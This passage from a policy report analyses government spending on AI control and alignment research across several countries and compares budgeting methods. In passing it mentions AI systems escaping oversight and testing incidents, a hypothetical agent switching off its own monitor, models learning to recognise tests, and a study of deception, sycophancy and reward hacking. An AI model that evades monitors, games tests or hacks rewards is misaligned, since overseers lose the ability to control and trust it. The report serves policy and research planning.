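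The risks that ministers emphasise have changed. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. By October 2026 the government was also discussing AI systems that escape human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says a major incident involving agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. In the preceding months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the new funding to the resulting pressure on governments.

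The political system also made it easier to secure a large budget. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so once the Treasury agrees to a four-year plan, the annual vote is rarely in doubt, an assurance the American centre does not have.

Critics have questioned what the money is for and what it can achieve. When the institute changed its name, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the loss of work on bias. The narrower remit helps anyone counting control research, because it leaves more of the budget for severe risks, but it also makes AISI's budget a poor guide to what Britain spends on the everyday harms of AI.

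Another objection is that Britain depends on the United States. British funding helped AISI get early access to AI models, but it could not stop the US government from interfering with them. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. The next speaker pointed out that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply with an American order.

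After the Budget, Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, welcomed the attention to safety but told Koopman that companies needed clearer guidance. More research alone will not provide that. If AISI finds a reliable way to contain an agent, somebody still has to turn it into instructions that a hospital or a small firm can follow. This is partly why the £120 million includes money for technical standards.

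## Finding the figures for the European Union, Canada, the Asia-Pacific and China

An auditor is also unlikely to find a budget line for control research in other countries. Most governments instead publish a sum for an institute, a tender or a broad programme. The table gives the closest figure for each government as of early December 2026, or "not established" where there is no reliable public figure.

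| Government | Closest figure | Period | What it pays for | Control or alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €9 million | One tender, opened in May 2025 | Risk models and tests for the AI Office | €1.8 million on loss of control, mostly testing |
| Canada | C$50 million, announced in 2024 and again in 2026 | Five years for the first; not established for the second | Institute and research grants | Some of the grants |
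| Australia | A$29.9 million | Four years | Institute | Not established |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion | Supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 | Guides, tools and benchmarks | Not established, probably little |
| South Korea | Not established | – | Institute | Not established |
| Singapore | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research on digital trust | Not established |
| India | ₹204.6 million | Five years from 2024 | "Safe and trusted" AI | Little or none in the first projects |
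| China | Not established | – | Laboratories, universities and grants | Not established |

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law on the largest models, buys part of its technical expertise from outside. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a €9 million tender in May 2025 for help assessing severe risks from these models. One of the tender's six lots concerns loss of control. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety organisations to apply for European money, values that lot at €1.8 million. The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the same value, and the one on cyberattacks has €2 million.

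The loss-of-control lot is a fifth of the tender, but it may include little control research in the narrow sense. Under the notice reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors would hold workshops with the AI Office, define risk scenarios and thresholds, and develop evaluation tools. This work would help the Office judge whether a model could escape its operators' control, but would not necessarily produce a better way of containing one.

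The Commission will also keep the tools private. This makes sense for a regulator, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them. But researchers elsewhere cannot reuse secret tests, so the argument that public money produces knowledge for everyone does not apply to this part of the spending.

The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, so a search of the EU's research budget alone would miss it. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that the safety research organisation FAR.AI would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract from the American testing centre to develop biological threat evaluations. Both governments' payments belong in an international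 total, though an auditor might ask whether they paid for some of the same work. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* announced the consultancy's own part, which covers risks to society. The EU's official award notices list the final price of each lot, which can be lower than the advertised maximum.

Contracts are only part of the cost, which also includes staff. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of 40 people in the unit costs €120,000 a year and the tender covers three years, the staff would cost €4.8 million a year and the contracts €3 million a year. An estimate based on tenders alone would then miss more than half of the spending. But most of these people enforce the law, so an auditor should count only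 the time they spend on research.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds work on trustworthy AI through calls for proposals that mix robustness and explainability with many other aims. The EU's public project database, CORDIS, lists a summary of each project and the EU's contribution to it. An auditor can apply the narrow test of control to those summaries and add up the contributions to the projects that pass, but nobody appears to have published that total.

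Some countries outside the EU pay to take part in its research programmes, so adding their research budgets to the EU's risks counting the same money twice. For example, the Japanese Cabinet Office's budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), includes ¥2.1 billion for taking part in Horizon Europe.

France and Germany have no separate figure for control research, and the amount each spends on it is not established. France set up INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, in February 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no legal identity of its own, so its costs lie mostly in their budgets. Germany's closest equivalent by name is the Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center, which the state largely funds. It works on making AI dependable in uses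 such as aviation, and much of that work is reliability engineering.

### Canada

In April 2024 Canada announced C$50 million for AI safety, alongside C$2 billion for computing and infrastructure and C$350 million to encourage the use of AI (CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024)). The federal budget spread the C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, distributes much of the country's public money for AI research. In November the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a research programme at CIFAR (CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024)).

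In June 2026, the government again announced C$50 million for the institute, as part of its new C$2.3 billion strategy, AI for All (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). Canada has promised a total of C$100 million since 2024 if this is new money, but C$50 million if the strategy includes the earlier promise. An auditor should check the department's spending estimates, which would also show the years covered, and report the two announcements separately until the question is settled.

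The grants are easier to follow. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme at CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, about a quarter of the average annual budget under the 2024 plan. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each, and infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes several of them. One, led by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Another looks for ways to align AI with human values. Both are alignment research, broadly defined. A tool for detecting foreign interference and a project to stop models from memorising private information in their training data fall outside that definition.

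If four of the ten projects turned out to concern alignment or control, they would account for C$400,000 of the first C$1 million. Applying the same 40 per cent to later grants would be a mistake, because the mix of topics changes. In February 2026, for example, CIFAR committed C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A month later it awarded slightly more for "sociotechnical" questions about how AI systems and society affect each other.

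Canada may also support control research under other budget headings. The Logic (2026) reported in May that CIFAR had allocated the last of C$162.2 million for a national programme of AI professorships, which had grown to 143 researchers. Some of these professors may work on safety, but their funding appears in the accounts as general AI research. The new strategy pays for about 70 more positions. An auditor would have to read the professors' research plans to identify which of them work on control.

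### Australia

Australia established its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the financial year in which senators questioned the minister about it. If that was the first of the four years, the remaining A$26.4 million provides an average of A$8.8 million a year. The four-year average of A$7.5 million would then be about twice the first year's budget and slightly below the later ones.

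Other sources give slightly different totals. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a Senate hearing document, lists A$29.8 million and indicates that funding will continue from 2029/30. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gives A$29.4 million. These differences hardly matter for policy, but an auditor should take the final number from the department's budget statement rather than the press.

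The institute's work covers more than control. Its head, Kate Conroy, told a forum in August 2026 that it would deal with harms already affecting Australians, especially the most vulnerable, as well as risks from the most advanced models. With less than A$10 million a year for both, it would have to choose its research projects carefully. It is not established how much of this is for control. Australia also contributes to the Alignment Project.

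Some members of parliament want a much larger institute. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked the minister why Australia's institute had so little money compared with those of Britain and Canada. Chaney (2026), a member of the lower house, proposed A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, about 13 times the current average. Chaney argued that the sum would be minor in a federal budget of A$735 billion and could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. The budget comparison shows that the country could afford the sum, but not that the institute could find enough researchers and worthwhile projects to spend it well.

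### Japan

Japan publishes many figures, but its ordinary annual budget leaves out most of the money for its AI Safety Institute. That money comes from supplementary budgets, which the government passes partway through the April-to-March fiscal year. According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, the institute received ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for 2024 and ¥8.8 billion from the one for 2025. At the plan's exchange rate, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million.

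The plan describes the institute's weaknesses. In April 2026 it had 31 staff, including people who also worked for other bodies. It could not develop tools for evaluating AI models or carry out evaluations itself, and relied on national laboratories and contractors. It did not test models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions, the kind of testing closest to control research. The Cabinet Office attributed these gaps to a shortage of people and money.

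Much of the new money will go on guidance and measurement. The planned work includes checking the safety of models' answers in Japanese, writing safety guidelines for AI agents, and researching robots that work beside people. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for part of the money, sets modest, countable targets. By March 2027 the institute should have produced a guide and a risk-assessment tool for advanced systems such as agents, as well as three datasets and a program for evaluating AI. However, a guide on securing an agent against hackers would not count as control research.

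The METI plan also shows how a table could count the same yen more than once. The money moves from the Cabinet Office to the economy ministry, then to the agency that hosts the institute, and then to private contractors. The table should include it at only one of these stages.

The shares of Japan's AI funding for governance and trustworthiness differ greatly between its ordinary and supplementary budgets. The Cabinet Office's summary of the ordinary budget for fiscal 2026, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists ¥502.7 billion for AI programmes, including ¥1.1 billion (0.2 per cent) for AI governance and ¥387.3 billion for developing AI models for robots and other machines. Its summary of the 2025 supplementary budget, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, lists ¥24 billion out of ¥438 billion (5.5 per cent) for making AI trustworthy. Together, the two budgets provide ¥25.1 billion out of ¥940.7 billion, or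 2.7 per cent. This combined figure is the fairest of the three because much of the supplementary money was available to spend in fiscal 2026.

About ¥800 million of the governance money is for research on the transparency and reliability of generative AI models, probably the closest item to alignment research in the ordinary budget. The education ministry had asked for ¥2.8 billion for this work, judging by the earlier request in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The supplementary budget may have covered some of the difference, so an auditor would need to check that before reporting a cut.

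The institute's funding after March 2027 is uncertain. The institute planned to grow to 60 people within a year and 100 within three, and Prime Minister Takaichi has asked for a body of 200, like Britain's. Because long-term staff need a regular budget, a panel of the governing party recommended annual operating grants, along with salaries above the civil service scale. In its budget request for 2027, the Cabinet Office included safety evaluation of high-performance AI in a new line of ¥100.9 billion, most of which appears to be for bringing specialised AI into industry. The line does not show whether the institute's funding will rise or fall.

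### South Korea, Singapore and India

The institutes in Canada, South Korea and Singapore build heavily on existing laboratories and universities. Japan's Cabinet Office groups the three together as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States test models with their own staff. Much of the three countries' safety spending may therefore appear in the accounts of a university or a research council.

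South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a state electronics laboratory. The country's whole AI budget is 9.9 trillion won, according to Digital Today, but most of it supports computing, companies and the use of AI, and the institute's share is not established. At the first meeting of the international network of institutes, South Korea also promised $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million in total, for research on the risks of AI-generated content, which does not count as control research.

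Singapore turned an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University into its AI safety institute in May 2024. The government had opened that centre two years earlier with S$50 million for research on digital trust, which also covers privacy and the secure sharing of data. The institute works on standard tests for language models, and Singapore's government runs a regular red-teaming competition with foreign participants. An auditor could reasonably list the S$50 million as the centre's starting budget, but not as a budget for AI safety.

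India's figures are unusually clear. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it allotted ₹103.7 billion over five years, of which ₹204.6 million (0.2 per cent, or about ₹41 million a year) was for "safe and trusted AI". The first projects dealt with topics such as bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms, not with containing an AI system that resists its operators. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute that would work through universities and other partners. The institute's budget is not established, and it can't be inferred from the 2024 allotment, which predates the announcement.

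### China

China has no known national total for spending on AI safety, let alone on control. Ministries, provinces and cities all fund AI research, and some of the laboratories they support both build large models and study their risks. Counting such a laboratory's whole budget as safety spending would be as misleading as counting all of the US National Science Foundation's AI grants.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's nearest counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents them abroad, but they keep their own staff and funding. No budget figure for the association has been established.

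Shanghai AI Laboratory, which receives public money, is a good place to look for control research. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including loss of control. The laboratory also develops its own models, so an auditor would need project accounts or staff numbers to separate spending on control research from spending on model development.

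University research is easier to trace through the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic science. Its calls normally list research topics and grant sizes. A hypothetical call for 20 projects of up to 500,000 Chinese yuan (¥) each would cost at most ¥10 million. If only two of those projects study how to keep a model under human control, at most ¥1 million belongs in the table. An auditor would have to repeat this calculation for each relevant call and would still miss projects funded by provinces or companies.

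Concordia AI's surveys, *State of AI Safety in China*, are the best-known English-language guide to this work in China. They track research papers, policies and the groups involved, and the 2025 edition found that the output of papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. That is good evidence that the field is growing, but paper output is a poor measure of public spending because a paper may come from a company or from a professor with no special grant.

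China's international AI initiatives are diplomatic commitments and do not show how much it spends on research at home. In July 2025 the government published a 13-point plan for the global governance of AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Japan's Cabinet Office links the proposal to China's promises of support for poorer countries.

#### One word for safety and security

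The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials use it for protecting data, preventing accidents, and keeping prohibited material out of a chatbot's answers. A translator who always translates it as "safety" can therefore make a censorship project look like research on controlling AI.

The Chinese term *anquan* is broad. Technical requirements for generative AI services that China issued in 2024 list 31 *anquan* risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of people's rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published later that year and revised in 2025, uses the same word but also discusses AI that escapes human control. An auditor therefore has to read each project's description, because the word *anquan* in a title doesn't show whether the project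 is about controlling AI.

Suppose a university reports spending ¥20 million on the *anquan* (safety or security) of large models: ¥12 million on filters for banned political content, ¥5 million on protecting users' data, and ¥3 million on preventing an agent from switching off its own monitor. Only the last project is control research in the narrow sense. The filters just restrict what a model may tell its users.

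Alignment projects are harder to classify. A Chinese project on "value alignment" may aim to make a model express officially approved opinions, or to stop it from deceiving its users. Researchers can use the same training methods for both, much as an American company may use one method to stop a model from producing insults and instructions for making weapons. The auditor should classify these projects by the behaviour they test and keep a separate entry for methods that serve several purposes. Otherwise the Chinese total could vary severalfold depending on the translator.

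### What the institutes share

The network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom has coordinated the network since November 2025. Neither China nor India is on the list, although the network held its fifth meeting in India in February 2026.

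Members mainly share methods. They run joint tests, in which several institutes examine AI models and compare their methods. The second exercise covered models' behaviour in different languages, and the third examined AI agents. The network published the results of both in July 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). At the meeting in India, the network also released a document on where members agree about evaluation and where questions remain. Members agreed, for example, that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. The purpose matters because a test of whether an agent leaks data gives a government little evidence about whether the agent would evade its monitor.

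Institutes can save money by sharing work, even if they don't transfer funds to each other. If five institutes need the same test and it costs £400,000 to develop, one can build it and the other four can each spend £50,000 adapting it, for a total of £600,000 instead of £2 million. In practice the savings are likely to be smaller, because members have different legal powers, security rules and access to models. The Japanese institute reports that differences in how countries organise the work make coordination harder.

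The network does not appear to have a common research fund. At its first meeting, in November 2024, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each funder would manage its own commitment. An auditor should record joint tests under the countries whose staff carried them out, without a separate entry for the network. The Alignment Project is the closest thing to an international fund for control research.

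## Comparing countries and deciding how much to spend

Published figures for national spending on this research cover different years, and some include budget requests, multi-year pledges or private gifts. Any one of these differences can change a comparison severalfold, so the figures need to be put on a common basis before they can show whether a government spends little or much. Even then, they cannot show how much a country should spend. To decide that, a government can estimate the cost of the tasks it wants done, reserve a share of its research budget, or look for gaps left by other funders.

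### Rules for a fair comparison

An auditor should compare countries' spending in the same year, or the nearest match. The US fiscal year 2026 overlaps by six months with each of Britain's 2025/26 and 2026/27 financial years. Either pairing is defensible, but AISI's budget falls by 9 per cent between those two British years, so the auditor should choose the pairing before working out the results.

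Comparisons between countries should separate requested or announced funding from money that a legislature has provided. The American centre's budget would be a third of AISI's under the president's request of $27 million for 2027, but it is about an eighth under the centre's 2026 appropriation.

Multi-year totals need to be divided by the number of years before they are compared. AISI's £240 million settlement covers four years, so comparing the full sum with the centre's $10 million gives a ratio of 32 to one, when the annual ratio is eight to one.

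Next, the auditor should subtract private money. The Alignment Project's £27 million total, reported in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, includes contributions from partners. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), about a fifth of the total.

Separating control research from testing and cybersecurity is the hardest step. If the American centre spent $3 million on control research and AISI spent £9 million ($12 million), as in the earlier hypothetical audits, AISI would spend four times as much on it as the American centre, half the ratio of their budgets.

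### The comparison for 2025/26

The table applies these rules as far as the public figures allow. It covers whole institutes, not control research alone.

| Country | Institute's annual budget | In US dollars | Per $1 million of GDP | Per $1 million of government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million | $10 million | $0.31 | $1.35 |
| United Kingdom | £66 million | $89 million | $22 | $49 |
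| Canada | C$10 million (five-year average) | $7 million | $3 | $17 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million (four-year average) | $5 million | $3 | $10 |

The American centre has the second-largest budget of the four in dollars but the smallest relative to GDP. Britain's figure relative to GDP is about 70 times as high, and those of Canada and Australia are eight to ten times as high. Counting the $5 million from the technology loan would raise the American figure to $0.47 but would not change the order.

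The ranking leaves out other funders, such as NSF and DARPA, so it can show that the American centre is small, but not that the United States does less control research than Australia.

The American GDP figure of $31.9 trillion follows from the debt forecasts in the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026). Federal spending was $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion* (2026). The post is a weak source, but subtracting its revenue figure of $5.4 trillion from its spending figure gives a deficit close to the official $1.99 trillion in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

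For Britain, HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* gives total spending of £1,360 billion, and *Budget 2025 fiscal insight*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives GDP of £3,043 billion. The exchange rate is $1.34 to the pound, which Hürriyet Daily News used in October. The Canadian and Australian rows use rounded totals of C$3.2 trillion and A$2.9 trillion for GDP, and C$590 billion and A$735 billion for federal spending. An error of a few per cent in any of these figures would not affect the conclusions.

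The last column is harder to compare across countries than the GDP column because Britain's total includes local councils, while the other three cover only the federal government. Adding American state and local spending would make the US figure even smaller.

Japan is not included because its institute received 23 times as much from one supplementary budget as from the one before. Treating either amount, or their average, as its normal annual budget would be misleading.

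### Is the American centre one-eighth the size of AISI?

In a story that ABC News carried in November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This is right for 2026/27, when AISI's planned budget is £60 million (about $80 million).

The ratio depends on the year and on what the auditor counts. The American centre's funding was about one-ninth of AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, or between a fifth and a sixth with the technology loan included. The story appeared two weeks after HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million. If AISI receives that money over three years and the American appropriation stays the same, the fraction will fall to about one-thirteenth.

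### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same fraction of its "total government budget" on its centre as Britain does. Official totals give a much lower result. AISI's £60 million is about £42 of every £1 million the British government plans to spend in 2026/27 (£1,419 billion in total). The same share of the US total of $7.4 trillion is $313 million. Using AISI's £66 million and the 2025/26 British spending total gives $359 million, still less than half of IFP's figure.

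The result depends mostly on which British total goes into the calculation:

| British total, 2026/27 | American total, 2026 | American equivalent of £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| All government spending, £1,419 billion | All federal spending, $7.4 trillion | $313 million |
| GDP, £3,165 billion | GDP, $31.9 trillion | $605 million |
| Departmental budgets, £665 billion | All federal spending, $7.4 trillion | $668 million |
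| Day-to-day departmental budgets, £521 billion | All federal spending, $7.4 trillion | $852 million |
| Departmental budgets, £665 billion | Discretionary spending, $1.88 trillion | $170 million |

The fourth row reproduces the published claim almost exactly. The text of IFP's report gives only the result, so the match could be a coincidence. An official who wants to quote the number can check it against the spreadsheet published with IFP's costings. If IFP did use the fourth row's inputs, its comparison is faulty, because day-to-day departmental budgets leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, which the American total includes. They also leave out capital spending, which probably includes most of AISI's budget.

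The last row compares British departmental budgets with the spending that Congress votes on each year, which CBO puts at $885 billion for defence and $996 billion for everything else. This comparison is closer but still imperfect, because Britain pays for its health service from departmental budgets, while the largest American health programmes fall outside the annual votes.

Matching Britain would therefore take about $310–360 million measured as a share of government spending, or $600–690 million measured as a share of GDP. Neither figure is a good target, because the cost of learning how to prevent a failure does not grow in proportion to GDP. For example, a test that shows whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent costs about the same to develop in a country of 70 million people as in one of 340 million. A larger economy does have more to lose from a failure, which is a reason to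 spend more.

### Costing the work task by task

A government can instead list what it wants an institute to do and price each task. IFP did this for the American centre in the same May 2026 report, using the duties in the government's AI Action Plan. IFP interviewed people at organisations that evaluate AI models and compared their staffing estimates with those of institutes such as AISI.

The study estimates the cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests and write baseline standards. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million a year, would carry out all the duties. The $27 million in the president's request would pay for the limited version, but the administration prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks prompted the study.

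Staff account for most of the cost. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It applies this rate to everyone, but acknowledges that the rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

The equipped centre's $84 million consists of:

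| Task | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts, grants and computing | About $32 million |

The four main tasks cost $52 million, enough for about 149 people at IFP's rate. IFP then adds support staff and 10 per cent for other overheads. It sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of the resulting sum (roughly $7 million) and computing at 8 per cent (roughly $6 million). Because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers some running costs, an auditor should check that the 10 per cent for overheads does not count any of them twice.

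The $84 million is a testing budget, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the cost of control research. Very little of it would pay for that research. IFP mentions control under the $3.5 million task, in which the centre would work with outside researchers on control, interpretability and robustness, and would also run hackathons. Even if the whole $3.5 million went to control, it would pay for only ten people. The limited centre could not take part in DARPA's work.

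IFP assumes that a set of tests, once built, will run "for many years" before needing major updates, so the engineers can move to other work. This also looks doubtful, because tests lose their value as models learn to pass or recognise them. A cautious budget would fund some of those engineers to stay on test development permanently.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, estimates that a more ambitious body would cost $67–155 million a year to run and a further $155–275 million to set up. Including setup, the average over five years is $98–210 million a year. Quoting only the running costs would leave out about a quarter to a third of the five-year total.

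The two proposals differ more in equipment than in staff. The Federation's version would have 80 to 150 technical staff, similar to the number that the budget for IFP's main tasks could pay for. It would also have a highly secure computing site, cut off from outside networks, where the government could hold a company's model and examine its internal workings. Holding the model creates a risk that a hostile state will steal it, and the memo argues that existing data centres are not secure enough to prevent this. The site might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train a large model in 2024.

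The Federation's proposal makes alignment, control and security research a core duty. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the staff would work on technical research. If spending were proportional to staff numbers, this work would receive between $27 million and $93 million a year, although the category also includes model testing.

Task-based costing suits a government that already knows what work it wants done. A legislator can remove a task and see how much money that saves, which is impossible with a budget set as a share of GDP. But the organisation asking for money, or an advocate for it, usually writes the list of tasks, so independent reviewers should price the same list separately before the vote.

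The source of funding should also suit the type of cost. IFP notes that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for part of a secure computing site but is a poor source for permanent salaries. IFP also estimates that NIST can redirect about 70 per cent of its $1.1 billion research account. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million would use nearly a tenth of that redirectable money, leaving less for other laboratory work.

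### Reserving a share of research spending

Another approach ties safety spending to the total budget for AI research. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors published the best-known proposal of this kind in *Science* in May 2024, after an earlier version in October 2023. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, an effort comparable to that spent on making AI more capable. They wrote that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

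Public budgets have since fallen far short of that share. In Japan, for example, one-third of the two AI budgets would have been about ¥314 billion, more than 12 times their allocation for governance and trustworthy AI. In the United States, federal spending on AI research was "well under $4 billion" a year in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The proposal would therefore have required up to $1.3 billion, more than 100 times the centre's appropriation.

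A fixed share has political advantages. Safety funding rises automatically when a government spends more on AI, and ministers do not have to justify each project to the finance ministry. A fixed share also makes the government's priorities clear, which may have been the main purpose of the 2024 proposal.

Requiring governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety works badly as an accounting rule, because the amount depends on what counts as AI research. Suppose a government spends $900 million on AI research and then reclassifies a $300 million supercomputer as AI infrastructure. The safety requirement rises from $300 million to $400 million, although the risks are the same. Moving the supercomputer back into general science lowers the requirement again. Agencies would also have a reason to relabel existing projects as safety, which would be easy because the original proposal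 also counts "ethical use".

The rule also fits governments less well than companies. When a company spends a third of its research budget on safety, the effort is in proportion to the systems it is building. Most public AI research does not produce frontier models, so a government that funds a lot of research on applying AI to crop diseases could have to spend more on safety than one that hosts the world's most powerful AI developer but funds little AI research itself. A fixed share could still serve as a minimum if the law defines both the safety spending and the total it is measured against, and the funder publishes what it counted.

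### Filling gaps that others leave

A public funder can also look at what companies and charities already pay for and fund what they don't. This has become harder because charitable funding is growing quickly. In 2026 the American funder Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, this is its largest AI safety grant, and most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made that same year.

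Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. The announcement does not give the grant's duration, so its annual value is unknown. The full $160 million would come to $80 million a year over two years, as much as AISI's whole budget for 2026/27, or $40 million a year over four.

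Resolution received confirmation of its funding six weeks after first speaking to the funder. A government programme that depends on an appropriation cannot move that quickly, so it has little reason to compete for projects that a large charity is eager to support. Control research may be a better use of public money than the mathematical theory of alignment, because Resolution's money is for alignment and only a small part of it can be regranted. Secure test sites and work with classified information are also good candidates for public money, because a charity would find them difficult to provide.

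Company spending is much harder to account for because companies' internal budgets for control research are not known. OpenAI's $7.5 million for outside research does not show how much it spends on its own staff. A public funder could ask companies how many people and how much computing they devote to control. Even confidential answers would help the funder avoid paying for duplicate work.

A government that directs its money at gaps left by other funders runs the risk that those funders will change course. Resolution depends on a single funder at first, although it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources. It expects more charitable money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become wealthy when Anthropic goes public. That money would depend partly on the success of the companies whose systems need controlling. If a government cut its own programme because charities were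 generous this year, it would have no staff or projects ready when the charities' priorities or the companies' share prices changed. A stable minimum of public funding, with only additional money directed at gaps, would reduce this risk.

### The shortage of researchers

Critics of larger budgets argue that the field lacks qualified people rather than money. If they are right, extra grants mostly raise pay. Suppose 100 researchers cost $350,000 each per year, or $35 million in total, and a new funder doubles that total. If only 20 more qualified people enter the field, the average cost per researcher rises to about $583,000.

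Evidence from funders partly supports this. A third of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing, which would make little sense if good candidates were plentiful. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries so they can compete for talent. Resolution is new, and its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at AISI, a public institute that already worked on the problem.

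Higher pay can still be worthwhile, because a researcher who leaves a company's capabilities team for a control project adds to the field and takes effort away from making AI more powerful. Resolution offers salaries well above those of universities and charities, but it will not match the shares leading companies give employees. IFP warns that the American centre will need to exceed the normal federal pay limit for senior staff, which it can do under existing special pay rules.

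The objection applies most strongly to the one-third rule. At $350,000 a person, $1.3 billion would pay for about 3,700 people, whereas AISI had about 100 technical staff by March 2026. No government could spend that much well within a year or two unless it defined safety very loosely. IFP's $84 million is more realistic, but it would still mean hiring well over 100 people in a federal agency that has struggled to keep a director. The low end of the Federation's range, 80 technical staff, is a more plausible early target.

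A shortage of specialists is less of a problem for funding that fills gaps, because the funder can choose projects that depend more on equipment or data. The funder can also pay for fellowships to train more researchers, although someone who starts a doctorate now may not lead a project for five years.

### When AI does part of the research

A newer objection is that budgets shouldn't be based on human staff, because AI systems can now do some of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a model's work is scored). Teams of five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours.

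Each agent read the literature, wrote a proposal and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed, so a model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent closed half the gap. The researchers combined several such scores so that a method had to improve every one of them to get more than zero, and they rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

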